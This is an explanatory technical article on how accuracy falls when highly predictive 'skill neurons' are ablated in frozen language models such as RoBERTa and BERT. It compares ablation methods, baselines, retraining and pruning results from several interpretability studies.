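# How accuracy degrades when highly predictive neurons are ablated in frozen language models

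## Frozen models, neurons and how an ablation curve is read

A pretrained language model is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, were learned from a very large body of text, usually by predicting a hidden word or the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer updates a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) and passes it on. Each layer contains thousands of small computing units called neurons.

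Some neurons in a language model track the answer to a task on which nobody trained the model. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) found single neurons in RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, that separate positive from negative film reviews about as accurately as the whole adapted model. They called these skill neurons. A neuron's predictivity is the accuracy of predicting the answer only from whether its activation exceeds a threshold. High predictivity doesn't show that the model needs the neuron. Researchers test that by ablation, which means stopping a unit from carrying its usual signal, and plot the model's accuracy against the share of units ablated. The shape of this ablation curve depends on the model and on several of the experimenter's choices.

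### Neurons and representation dimensions

A transformer layer has two main parts. Self-attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Wang and colleagues write the feed-forward network as

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the token's vector of d numbers, K and V are weight matrices with dₘ rows and d columns, b₁ and b₂ are bias vectors, and f is a simple non-linear function applied to each number separately. The layer first takes the inner product of x with every row of K, so each row acts as a pattern to match against the token. It then adds b₁ and applies f to get a list of dₘ numbers. Finally, it multiplies each number by the corresponding row of V and adds up the results. The i-th number in the list is the activation of neuron i on that token. The activation changes with the input, but the neuron's weights, which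 are row i of K and row i of V, stay the same.

BERT-base, a transformer from 2018, has d = 768 and dₘ = 3,072, so its 12 layers hold 36,864 neurons. The largest model examined in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) has 88 layers of 28,672 neurons, a little over 2.5 million in total.

Many recent models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use a gated version of the formula. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron has two input patterns and that its activation is the product Swish(x_gate) · x_in. Swish is close to zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones roughly unchanged. Since x_in can have either sign, a gated neuron can be strongly positive on one input and strongly negative on another. Setting its activation to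 zero therefore puts it in the middle of its range, whereas the same change puts a neuron close to its resting state in BERT.

Each attention or feed-forward part adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. One coordinate of this vector is a representation dimension. Some papers call these coordinates neurons too, including *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) and *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026). Blicharz and Grunwald note that the word has two meanings. Two papers can therefore both remove "1% of neurons" from BERT and mean different things. Ablating a feed-forward neuron removes one contribution to the stream and leaves the others in place, while overwriting a representation dimension erases everything the earlier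 layers had added to that coordinate.

There is also a theoretical reason to treat residual-stream coordinates and feed-forward neurons differently. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every part of a transformer connects to the stream through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust all the matrices to match without changing the model's function. By this argument, single coordinates should have no special meaning, and information about a label should be spread over many of them. Real models depart from this. In a model with 200 million parameters, the paper reports 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer, out of 1,280. It provisionally attributes them to the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. The argument does not apply to feed-forward neurons, because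 f acts on each of them separately and a rotation at that point would change the function.

### What "frozen" leaves open to training

A frozen model keeps its pretrained weights. To get classifications out of it a researcher usually trains something small and adds it.

Wang and colleagues mainly used soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input as if they were extra words. The model then fills a blank with a word that stands for the label. Adapters are small extra layers between the model's own layers. BitFit trains only the biases. These belong to the model, but K and V don't change, so each neuron keeps its weights even though its activation on a given sentence may shift. The last option is a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that takes the model's activations as input, so the language model itself doesn't have to output an answer.

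Freezing is useful here because a predictive neuron's weights must then come from pretraining. It also means that an ablation curve always describes the frozen model together with whatever the researcher trained on top. If that is a probe, the vertical axis shows the probe's accuracy.

### Ways of disabling a unit

To ablate a unit, the experimenter overwrites its activation while the model runs. Choosing the new value is difficult. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which it can do harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the old value carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the new value carries information of its own, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the unit was contributing, but an ablation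 curve shows the sum of both.

Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets a unit's activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes only the information that varies across the reference set. If the set consists of film reviews, the unit still carries the information that the text is a film review, but no longer distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones. This is often the desired effect, but the mean can still be an unusual value for the unit. If a neuron's activation is high for one label and low for the other, its mean lies in between, where the activation may rarely fall.

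Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Li and Janson class this kind of noise as a partial ablation because the original signal remains beneath it. How much of the signal the noise destroys depends on how large the noise is compared with the unit's own variation.

A fourth method, resample ablation, replaces the unit's activation with its activation from a run on another input. This guarantees a value the unit really takes, but that value carries information about the wrong input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that resampling differs greatly from mean ablation even when both use the same reference data, since mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many separate insertions. In the sharpest version, which Han and colleagues call counterfactual ablation,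 the experimenter picks another input with the opposite correct answer.

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that hurts the model least. The loss under any random replacement that is independent of the input is an average of losses under constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss under the best constant. The best constant therefore does the least damage of any method that removes all information about the input. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the damage measured with the usual methods is spoofing. But the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and spoofing may be less of a problem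 for single neurons. The method also requires an optimisation run, and the best constants depend on which units are ablated together.

Han and colleagues compared three of the methods on the same sets of feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 1.77 million such neurons. They used a gradient-based estimate to select the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, then measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind.

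| Kind of task | Value from an opposite input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The values in the first column are three to eight times those in the second. Han and colleagues expected this, because a value from an opposite input is "actively misleading" and drives the model towards the wrong answer. Their method of choosing neurons probably widens the gap, since it relies on an estimate of the effect of this same replacement. Zero and mean ablation give similar results here, and neither is consistently harsher.

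Agreement between zero and mean ablation can be weak evidence that the choice between them doesn't matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations between the two methods of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, the mean activation was about 0.0001 or less, so both methods set the units to practically the same value. The study also used a single mean for all units in all layers, which is much cruder than using each unit's own mean.

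The choice of replacement value matters even when the ablated units are picked at random. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros, to 49.7% with means, and to between 17.9% and 27.0% with activations from other inputs. Those inputs were random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so part of the extra drop may come from how unusual they are. Still, the difference between a curve made with zeros and one made with resampling largely reflects the ablation method.

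### The parts of the curve

The units along the horizontal axis must be removed in some order, and the experimenter usually ranks them by a score such as predictivity and ablates from the top down. The same percentage on this axis can represent very different numbers of units, since 1% of the neurons is 369 in BERT and nearly 17,700 in Qwen2.5-32B.

A fall in accuracy means little unless it is compared with a random baseline, the fall caused by ablating the same number of randomly chosen units. The experimenter should average this baseline over several draws. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the top 1% of units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, and mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the drop did not depend on the selection. Random ablation has much less effect on some other models. *Tiny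 Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) removed random units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until its accuracy on four benchmarks reached zero, which took nearly 10% of all units. A good baseline also matches the location of the units. The same study drew random units from within each type of module, to check that removing its chosen units was not harmful merely because they were in an important module.

Wang and colleagues measure the area between the accuracy curve for ablating units in ranked order and the curve for ablating them in random order. A larger area means the ranking is better at finding units that matter more than average.

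Antverg and Belinkov also test each ranking in reverse. If a ranking is good, its reverse should do worse than a random order, so the random curve should lie between the two. Their probes receive only the first k units of a ranking, so a good ranking gives high accuracy at small k. In almost half of their 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe affected the comparison, and one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking could outperform another probe with its supposedly best ranking.

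The floor of an ablation curve depends on how common each label is. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50%. When one label makes up 70% of the examples, a model that always gives that label scores 70%, so a curve that levels off there shows no remaining ability on the task. Scores can also fall below chance. Han and colleagues count a pair of opposite questions as solved only if the model gets both right, which puts chance at 25%. The old and small GPT-2 scored between 3% and 9% on their reasoning tasks because it preferred the same answer to both questions, which this rule scores as zero. Similarly, when random ablation drives Llama to zero on MMLU, a test with four options per question, the model has probably stopped producing usable answers, so the score is weak evidence of what knowledge remains.

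It also helps to plot a second curve for a task the ablation did not target. The ratio of the accuracy loss on the target task to the loss on the other task measures the ablation's specificity, and it can shrink as the share of ablated neurons grows. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues found that ablating 0.05% of the neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on related tasks and 1.2 on unrelated ones, a ratio of about 13. Ablating 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6.

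### Retraining after the ablation

In the procedure described so far, the experimenter trains the prompt or probe on the intact model and does not retrain it after ablating units. The resulting curve shows whether the system relies on those units. If the experimenter instead trains a new prompt or probe after each ablation, the curve shows whether the remaining units still hold enough information for the task. The two curves can differ greatly.

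In image classification, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant. A classifier trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, but the same architecture trained from scratch on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures still contained much of the information needed to classify them, and the first classifier failed mostly because it had never seen such pictures. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend that a fair test of an importance ranking remove the pixels it ranks highest, retrain the model, and always compare the result with that of a random ranking.

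They also tested the idea on artificial data with 16 input features, 4 of which carried the label. They deliberately inverted the ranking so that the 12 useless features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until more than 75% of the features had been removed and the removal reached the 4 useful ones. Each point on the curve requires a full training run, which has kept the method to small scale, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the trend of such a curve partly reflects the structure of the data, however good or bad the ranking is.

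These experiments removed parts of the input and retrained the whole network. With a frozen language model, only the part added to it needs retraining, which takes less compute and gives the system less room to recover. Wang and colleagues did something close to this. In the top nine layers of RoBERTa, they fixed 98% of the neurons at their mean activation, kept the most predictive 2%, and tuned the prompt on this reduced model. Accuracy on film-review sentences was 89.3%, compared with 91.8% for the intact model. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it was 70.0%, compared with 76.8%. A small set of neurons, together with the lower layers and attention, is thus enough for most of the performance. The intact model may not depend on this set, though, because a different 2% might have done nearly as well.

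Probing studies usually retrain the classifier. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) trains a classifier on all neurons, ranks them, and then trains new classifiers on the top N, increasing N until accuracy is close to the full classifier's. The final N is the number of neurons that suffice for a probe.

### A hundred units that each carry the label

A small calculation shows that predictivity and dependence are only loosely connected. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of a hundred units has activation 0.5y plus independent standard normal noise. The sign of one unit's activation matches y unless the noise outweighs the 0.5y term, so it is correct with probability Φ(0.5), or 69.1%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

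If the model adds up all hundred activations and answers with the sign of the sum, then with m units left the signal in the sum is 0.5m and the noise has standard deviation √m. The accuracy is therefore Φ(0.5m/√m) = Φ(0.5√m). It is still 97.7% with 16 units left, and falls to 94.3% with 10 and 84.1% with 4.

A quite different model could have units with the same predictivity. The noise might be shared, so that all hundred units are copies of one another. Or the units might be independent, as before, but the model's output might depend only on the sign of one of them.

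| Units zeroed, in random order | Sum of independent units | Sum of identical copies | One unit used (average over orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 99.99% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 69.1% | 59.6% |
| 84 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 53.1% |
| 90 | 94.3% | 69.1% | 51.9% |
| 96 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 50.8% |
| 99 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A fourth model gives the hundred units no weight because its answer comes from elsewhere, so its ablation curve is flat. Every unit in all four models has a predictivity of 69.1%, so predictivity does not determine the shape of the curve. The shape depends on the weight the model gives each unit and how much the units duplicate one another.

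The first model also shows a weakness in the comparison with random units. It depends completely on the hundred units, but because they are all alike, ablating them in order of predictivity lowers accuracy no faster than ablating them in random order. The two curves coincide, and the area between them is zero. The curves differ only when some units matter more than others.

Retraining can even reverse the result of an ablation. In the model that uses one unit, zeroing that unit lowers accuracy to 50%. Fitting a new readout to the other 99 units then raises accuracy above 99.99%, far higher than before the ablation.

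The effect also depends on the method of ablation. If 40 units of the first model are set to zero, accuracy stays at 99.99%. If they are instead given activations from an input with the opposite label, they push toward the wrong answer, the net signal falls from 50 to 10 against noise of 10, and accuracy drops to 84.1%. With 50 units replaced this way, accuracy is at chance, and beyond that the model is wrong more often than right. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every unit would barely change accuracy, because the units already vary ten times as much. RoBERTa's activations have their own scale, so this is not a criticism of Wang and colleagues' choice of 0.1, but a noise level is hard to interpret without knowing how much the units vary.

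Real data can behave much like the first model. Blicharz and Grunwald took the 9,216 representation dimensions that frozen BERT produces for one summary token over its 12 layers and trained probes on them to tell human text from the output of six text generators. For each generator, nearly every repetition of the selection picked the same 45 to 62 dimensions, and a probe restricted to these reached 86.5% to 97.2%. They then took a probe trained on all the dimensions and, without retraining it, set the selected ones to their means. For five of the six generators the loss was at most 0.11 percentage points, about the same as for random dimensions. For the sixth, Cohere's model, it was 1.06 points, against 0.06 for random dimensions. The probe could thus do almost entirely without dimensions that nearly suffice on their own. The ablation changed only the probe's inputs, after BERT had finished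 its computation, so the result concerns the probe and its many overlapping inputs. The experiment did not test whether BERT's own word predictions depend on those dimensions.

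## Adding noise to skill neurons in RoBERTa

Units with the same predictivity can give very different ablation curves, so a real model's curve has to be measured. Wang and colleagues measured it for skill neurons in RoBERTa and presented the results in December 2022 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. They scored every neuron by predictivity, added noise to the highest-scoring neurons, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from adding noise to random neurons. Later work on skill neurons often keeps this design but changes the model, the score or the ablation method.

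Wang and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, which has the same dimensions as BERT-base, with 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. They tested it on seven English classification tasks. Three are sentiment tasks: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole reviews) and Tweet (posts labelled positive, neutral or negative). Two are inference tasks: MNLI (whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither) and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The last two, AG News and DBpedia, are topic tasks. Wang and colleagues reduced these to two labels each, business or sports for AG News and companies or athletes for DBpedia, which makes them easy.

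### How the neurons are scored

To score the neurons, Wang and colleagues first tuned a soft prompt of 127 vectors, each with 768 numbers (97,536 trainable numbers in total), until RoBERTa tended to fill the blank with the right label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative".

Wang and colleagues then read each neuron's activation at the prompt tokens, not at the words of the sentence. Each prompt token enters the model as the same vector every time, so a neuron's activation there differs between sentences only because of the information that self-attention brings in from the sentence. They also tried the method of earlier studies, which takes a neuron's average or highest activation over the words of the input, but it found hardly any highly predictive neurons on IMDB. They leave the reason to future work.

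The baseline b(N, p) of neuron N on prompt token p is its mean activation there over the training set. The neuron can now act as a classifier: an activation above the baseline means label 1 (positive, in a sentiment task), and anything else means label 0. Its accuracy on the development set, a part of the data kept out of the training, is

Acc(N, p) = share of development examples x for which "a(N, p, x) > b(N, p)" matches the label

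where a(N, p, x) is the neuron's activation on p when the input is x. A neuron that is high for negative sentences and low for positive ones is just as informative, so the predictivity on this token is

Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

Suppose the development set has 10 positive and 10 negative sentences, and a neuron exceeds its baseline on 1 of the positive and 8 of the negative ones. The rule "above baseline means positive" is right for that 1 positive sentence and the 2 negative ones where the neuron stayed low, so Acc = 3/20 = 0.15. The opposite rule is right for the other 17, so the predictivity is 0.85. Wang and colleagues compare such neurons to inhibitory neurons in the brain, which contribute to a function by suppressing activity.

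Each neuron gets 127 of these scores per prompt, and Wang and colleagues keep the highest. They repeat the whole procedure five times, with a different starting prompt and a different order of training data, and average the five results:

Pred(N) = (1/5) Σᵢ max over p in Pᵢ of Pred(N, p)

Pᵢ is the prompt from run i. The maximum has to come before the average because the vector at a given position in one run has no particular relation to the vector at that position in another. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging over the prompt tokens, and counting only neurons that are high for label 1. Both gave much lower scores on SST-2.

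The score is the best of many attempts, so some of it could be luck. Each prompt has about 4.7 million pairs of a neuron and a prompt token. On SST-2's 13,470 development sentences, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. If every pair were an independent random guess, the highest accuracy would be about 52.3%. The best real neurons on SST-2 score above 90%, so luck explains almost none of their predictivity.

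Unequal labels would be a bigger problem, because a neuron could have high accuracy without tracking sentiment. A few enormous activations could raise a neuron's mean so much that it falls below baseline on nearly every sentence. If 80% of the sentences are negative, its accuracy would be about 80%. The risk is greatest in tasks with three labels, which Wang and colleagues split into two yes-or-no subtasks. For MNLI, the first subtask is entailment against contradiction and the second is neutral against the rest. Their published code, *Skill Neuron*, balances the labels in both. Both subtasks keep the prompt from the original three-label task, and the final set of skill neurons takes equal numbers from each, so the top 100 for MNLI include 50 from each subtask.

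Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by predictivity, which is a correlation. They considered ablating each neuron separately and ranking by the damage, but rejected this because it would take too much computation. On SST-2 it would mean running 13,470 development sentences through the model 36,864 times, or about 500 million runs for one prompt. Predictivity needs only a single pass over the training and development sets.

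### One neuron against the whole model

The table below gives the predictivity of the best single neuron for each of the five two-label tasks. Tweet and MNLI have three labels, which no single neuron can separate, so Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the activations of the best neuron from each of their two subtasks. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Prompt-tuned RoBERTa | Skill neurons | Neurons used |
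|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 1 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 1 |
| Tweet | 70.0 | 56.0 | 2 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 | 2 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 1 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 1 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 1 |

On all five two-label tasks, the single neuron's accuracy is within half a point of the model's. The MNLI pair is about two points less accurate than the model, roughly the same as the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues describe the neurons as comparable to prompt tuning on every task, but on Tweet they fall 14 points short.

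The Tweet result is even weaker when compared with a realistic baseline. Wang and colleagues list 33.3% as the accuracy of random guessing among three labels. When they applied their method to a RoBERTa with random, untrained weights, it scored 48.3% on Tweet with a standard deviation of 0.0 over the five runs. This lack of variation suggests that the regression gave the most common label every time. The tuned model beats 48.3% by 21.7 points, and the two skill neurons beat it by 7.7, about a third as much.

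The close match on the other tasks could mean that the neurons contribute to the model's decision, or only that they reflect it. Once some layer has worked out the sentiment of a review and written it into the residual stream, a later neuron that picks up this information will be about as accurate as the model, and will probably make many of the same mistakes. Adding noise to such a neuron should reduce the model's accuracy very little, which is one reason the ablation is needed.

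### Accuracy as the noise spreads

For the ablation, Wang and colleagues kept the tuned prompt unchanged and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations of a growing share of neurons. Their code generates files that mark up to the top 19% of neurons. The top 5% is 1,843 neurons. As a control, they added the same noise to random neurons.

Wang and colleagues published the results as curves, without a table of values. On Tweet, accuracy falls much faster when they add noise to neurons in order of predictivity for Tweet than when they add it in random order. The other six tasks show the same gap. Predictivity therefore helps identify which groups of neurons the prompted model depends on. Ordering the neurons by a "selectivity index" from earlier work on image classifiers instead produced a curve no steeper than the random one.

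The experiment does not test whether any single neuron is necessary, because even 1% of RoBERTa's neurons is 369 neurons. The neuron that can separate positive from negative reviews on its own might be dispensable, and the damage might come from hundreds of similar neurons losing their signal at the same time.

The noise also complicates the comparison with random neurons. If neuron i receives noise εᵢ, the output of its feed-forward network changes by εᵢ times Vᵢ, the row of output weights that belongs to that neuron. With independent noise on a set of neurons in one layer, the expected squared length of the total change is

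0.1² × Σᵢ |Vᵢ|²

This expression does not include the neurons' activations, so adding noise to a neuron with large output weights causes a large disturbance whatever the neuron encodes. If highly predictive neurons have larger output weights than average, adding noise to them would reduce accuracy more than adding noise to random neurons, even if their information about the label were irrelevant.

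A fixed noise level is also hard to apply to other models. T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so when Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) repeated the study on both models in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, they set the neurons to zero instead. The *Skill Neuron* code also offers zero and mean ablation, but noise is the recommended option.

### Noise in the order of another task

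Wang and colleagues had a better control than random neurons. Each of the seven tasks gives its own ranking of all the neurons, so they could add noise in the order of one task's ranking and measure accuracy on another task. The top neurons in every ranking are highly predictive for some task. If noise in these neurons lowered accuracy only because highly predictive neurons tend to have large weights or sit in sensitive layers, adding noise in the order of a topic task's ranking should lower accuracy on Tweet about as much as using another sentiment task's ranking.

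On Tweet it did not. Accuracy fell much faster under the rankings from SST-2 and IMDB, the other two sentiment tasks, than under the rankings from the inference and topic tasks. To measure this for all pairs of tasks, Wang and colleagues defined the neuronal importance of a source task s to an evaluation task t as the area between two accuracy curves. In symbols,

I(s, t) = ∫₀ᴿ [A_random,t(r) − A_s,t(r)] dr

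Here r is the share of neurons with noise, R is the largest share tested, A_random,t(r) is the accuracy on t when the noise is added to random neurons, and A_s,t(r) is the accuracy on t when it is added to the top neurons for s. Suppose both curves fall in straight lines as the share rises from 0 to 0.19, the random curve from 90% to 88% and the ordered curve from 90% to 70%. The gap grows from 0 to 18 points, so the area between them is ½ × 0.19 × 18 = 1.71. The area is zero when the ranking is no better than chance at finding neurons that matter, and negative when it is worse.

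Wang and colleagues averaged the areas over five runs, then converted them to z-scores for each evaluation task by subtracting the mean over the source tasks and dividing by the standard deviation. The z-scores were clearly higher when the source and evaluation tasks were of the same type. Sentiment neurons mattered most for sentiment tasks, and the same held for inference and topic tasks.

Z-scores preserve the order of the source tasks but not the size of the effect. If six source tasks have an importance of 5 for some evaluation task and the seventh has 6, the z-scores are the same as if six had 0 and the seventh had 10. In the first case, perturbing any of the seven sets of neurons does a similar, large amount of damage, while in the second only one set has any effect. The z-scores support the claim that same-type neurons matter more, but they don't show how much topic classification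 accuracy the model loses without its sentiment neurons. The raw curves for each task do show this, and on Tweet the difference is large.

The neuron rankings are consistent with this. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was clearly higher between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types. This comparison concerns only which neurons track which labels and involves no ablation.

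When Wang and colleagues computed the correlations separately for each layer, they found that the same neurons tend to rank highly for different tasks in low layers, and that the rankings become more task-specific from the bottom layer to the top. They describe this as consistent with earlier probing work, *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), but the match is only partial. That study found a steady rise in task-specificity in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, but not in transformers, whose middle layers transferred best to new tasks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues compared rankings of single neurons at prompt tokens, while the 2019 study trained probes on whole layers. Still, the evidence for a steady trend in RoBERTa comes from Wang and colleagues alone.

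Skill neurons also help predict whether a soft prompt tuned for one task will work on another. An earlier method predicts this from the overlap between the neurons that the two tasks' prompts activate. Across the seven tasks, the rank correlation between this overlap and actual transfer success was 0.53. When Wang and colleagues counted only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task, the correlation rose to 0.71, so the ranking seems to discard neurons that have little to do with the task.

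### Words or sentiment

A neuron could predict sentiment by responding to particular words, which would be a much shallower ability than judging a review. To check for this, Wang and colleagues listed the words whose input vectors are most and least similar to the weights of the top neuron for each task, and the words on which that neuron is most and least active on average. They concluded that the words listed for SST-2 do not convey sentiment.

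The paper's own word lists make this doubtful. The words least similar to the top SST-2 neuron include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", and the words with the lowest average activation include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers". Most of the other words in the lists, many of them fragments such as "ITIES" or "ause", have no obvious link to sentiment, but the lowest-ranked words look more negative than a random sample of vocabulary would. The neuron may respond partly to negative words, though responding to single words could hardly account for all of its 91.6% accuracy.

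The other test concerns the label words. The prompt is tuned so that RoBERTa fills the blank with "Positive" or "Negative", which means a skill neuron might only help to produce those two words and have nothing to do with sentiment. Wang and colleagues retuned the prompts five times, each time with label words drawn at random from RoBERTa's vocabulary. The resulting neuron rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence against that explanation, because the same neurons predict the label almost regardless of the word the model has to produce.

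### Pretraining or the prompt

Prompt tuning leaves RoBERTa's weights frozen but changes the input that its neurons receive. A prompt with nearly 100,000 trained numbers might steer information about the label into neurons that would otherwise have no connection with it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for skill neurons without tuning, using prompts made of random vectors and prompts written by a person in ordinary words. As a lower bound, they also used a RoBERTa with random weights and random prompts. The last column of the table repeats the results with tuned prompts.

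| Task | Guessing | Random weights | Random prompt | Written prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

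The topic neurons clearly come from pretraining, since neurons found with a random prompt already reach 96.0% and 98.8% accuracy, and tuning adds little. Film reviews are an intermediate case, with neuron accuracy of about 75% to 83% before tuning and 92% after.

On MNLI, the best pair of neurons reaches about 40% accuracy without tuning, only a little better than guessing, and 74.7% with tuning. On Tweet, the untuned prompts do no better than random weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons are most likely generated in pretraining and that prompt tuning only makes their specificity visible. This fits the topic tasks well, but on MNLI the high predictivity depends on both the neuron and the tuned prompt. RoBERTa may contain neurons that could track entailment given the right input, but the tuned prompt supplies much of that input.

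The stronger evidence comes from frozen models adapted without the soft prompts used to find the skill neurons. Wang and colleagues trained one set of models with adapters and another with BitFit, then added noise to the neurons in order of their predictivity under prompt tuning. If the prompts had forced label information into arbitrary neurons, those neurons should matter no more than random ones in these models.

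On IMDB, the BitFit model lost accuracy much faster when the noise followed the prompt-based ranking than when it was random. The curves for the other tasks and for adapters have the same general shape. Neuronal importance, averaged over adapters and BitFit, was again higher for tasks of the same type. So at least part of what makes these neurons useful was present in the frozen model before anyone tuned a prompt. The ablation still uses a fixed noise level, which is a weakness, but the agreement between three quite different methods of adaptation is hard to explain as an artefact of the prompt.

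### Keeping only 2% of the neurons

The last experiment is the pruning test, in which Wang and colleagues kept only the most predictive 2% of neurons active in RoBERTa's top nine layers and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. A neuron with a constant activation adds the same vector to its layer's output on every input. These vectors can go into the bias,

b₂′ = b₂ + Σᵢ bᵢVᵢ

where the sum runs over the fixed neurons and bᵢ is the baseline of neuron i. The weights of the fixed neurons then become unnecessary. This deletes about a third of the model and leaves 66.6% of its parameters.

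The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, before pruning and after pruning with the prompt retuned on the smaller model.

| Task | Full model | Pruned and retuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 89.3 | −2.5 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 87.6 | −4.0 |
| Tweet | 70.0 | 69.0 | −1.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 70.0 | −6.8 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 81.0 | −4.7 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 99.8 | +1.0 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.0 | −0.7 |

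The pruned model ran about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on a single processor, and Wang and colleagues call its accuracy generally comparable to that of the full model. The two inference tasks lost the most accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that they use more neurons than sentiment or topic classification, although seven tasks provide only weak evidence. The gain on AG News is strange and may be a misprint, since it would mean that removing a third of the model's parameters cut its error rate from 1.2% to 0.2%.

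The 2% figure covers only the nine pruned layers, which kept about 550 neurons. The three lowest layers kept all 9,216 of theirs, so more than a quarter of RoBERTa's feed-forward neurons remained.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent who did what in a sentence, treats ablation followed by training as a test of whether a neuron is necessary for learning the task. Wang and colleagues' pruning experiment is similar, but it measures whether the kept neurons are enough for a new prompt to work. To test necessity, they would have had to remove the top 2% of neurons, keep the rest and retune the prompt.

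The paper also reports no run that keeps a random 2% of neurons. Such a run would show whether the choice of neurons matters once the prompt has adapted, and it may well not matter for the topic tasks.

In later pruning work that bears indirectly on this question, *SKIP*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tuned prompts on BERT and RoBERTa until the training loss stopped improving, then removed feed-forward neurons and continued tuning. They ranked the neurons by attribution, which they calculated from only twenty examples by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activation. They then used a binary search to find how many neurons they could remove before accuracy on a small evaluation sample fell. On RoBERTa-base, they removed about 34% of the parameters for SST-2 and 33% for IMDB, almost the same share as in the earlier experiment. Accuracy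 fell from 93.3% to 91.9% on SST-2 and from 94.5% to 93.4% on IMDB.

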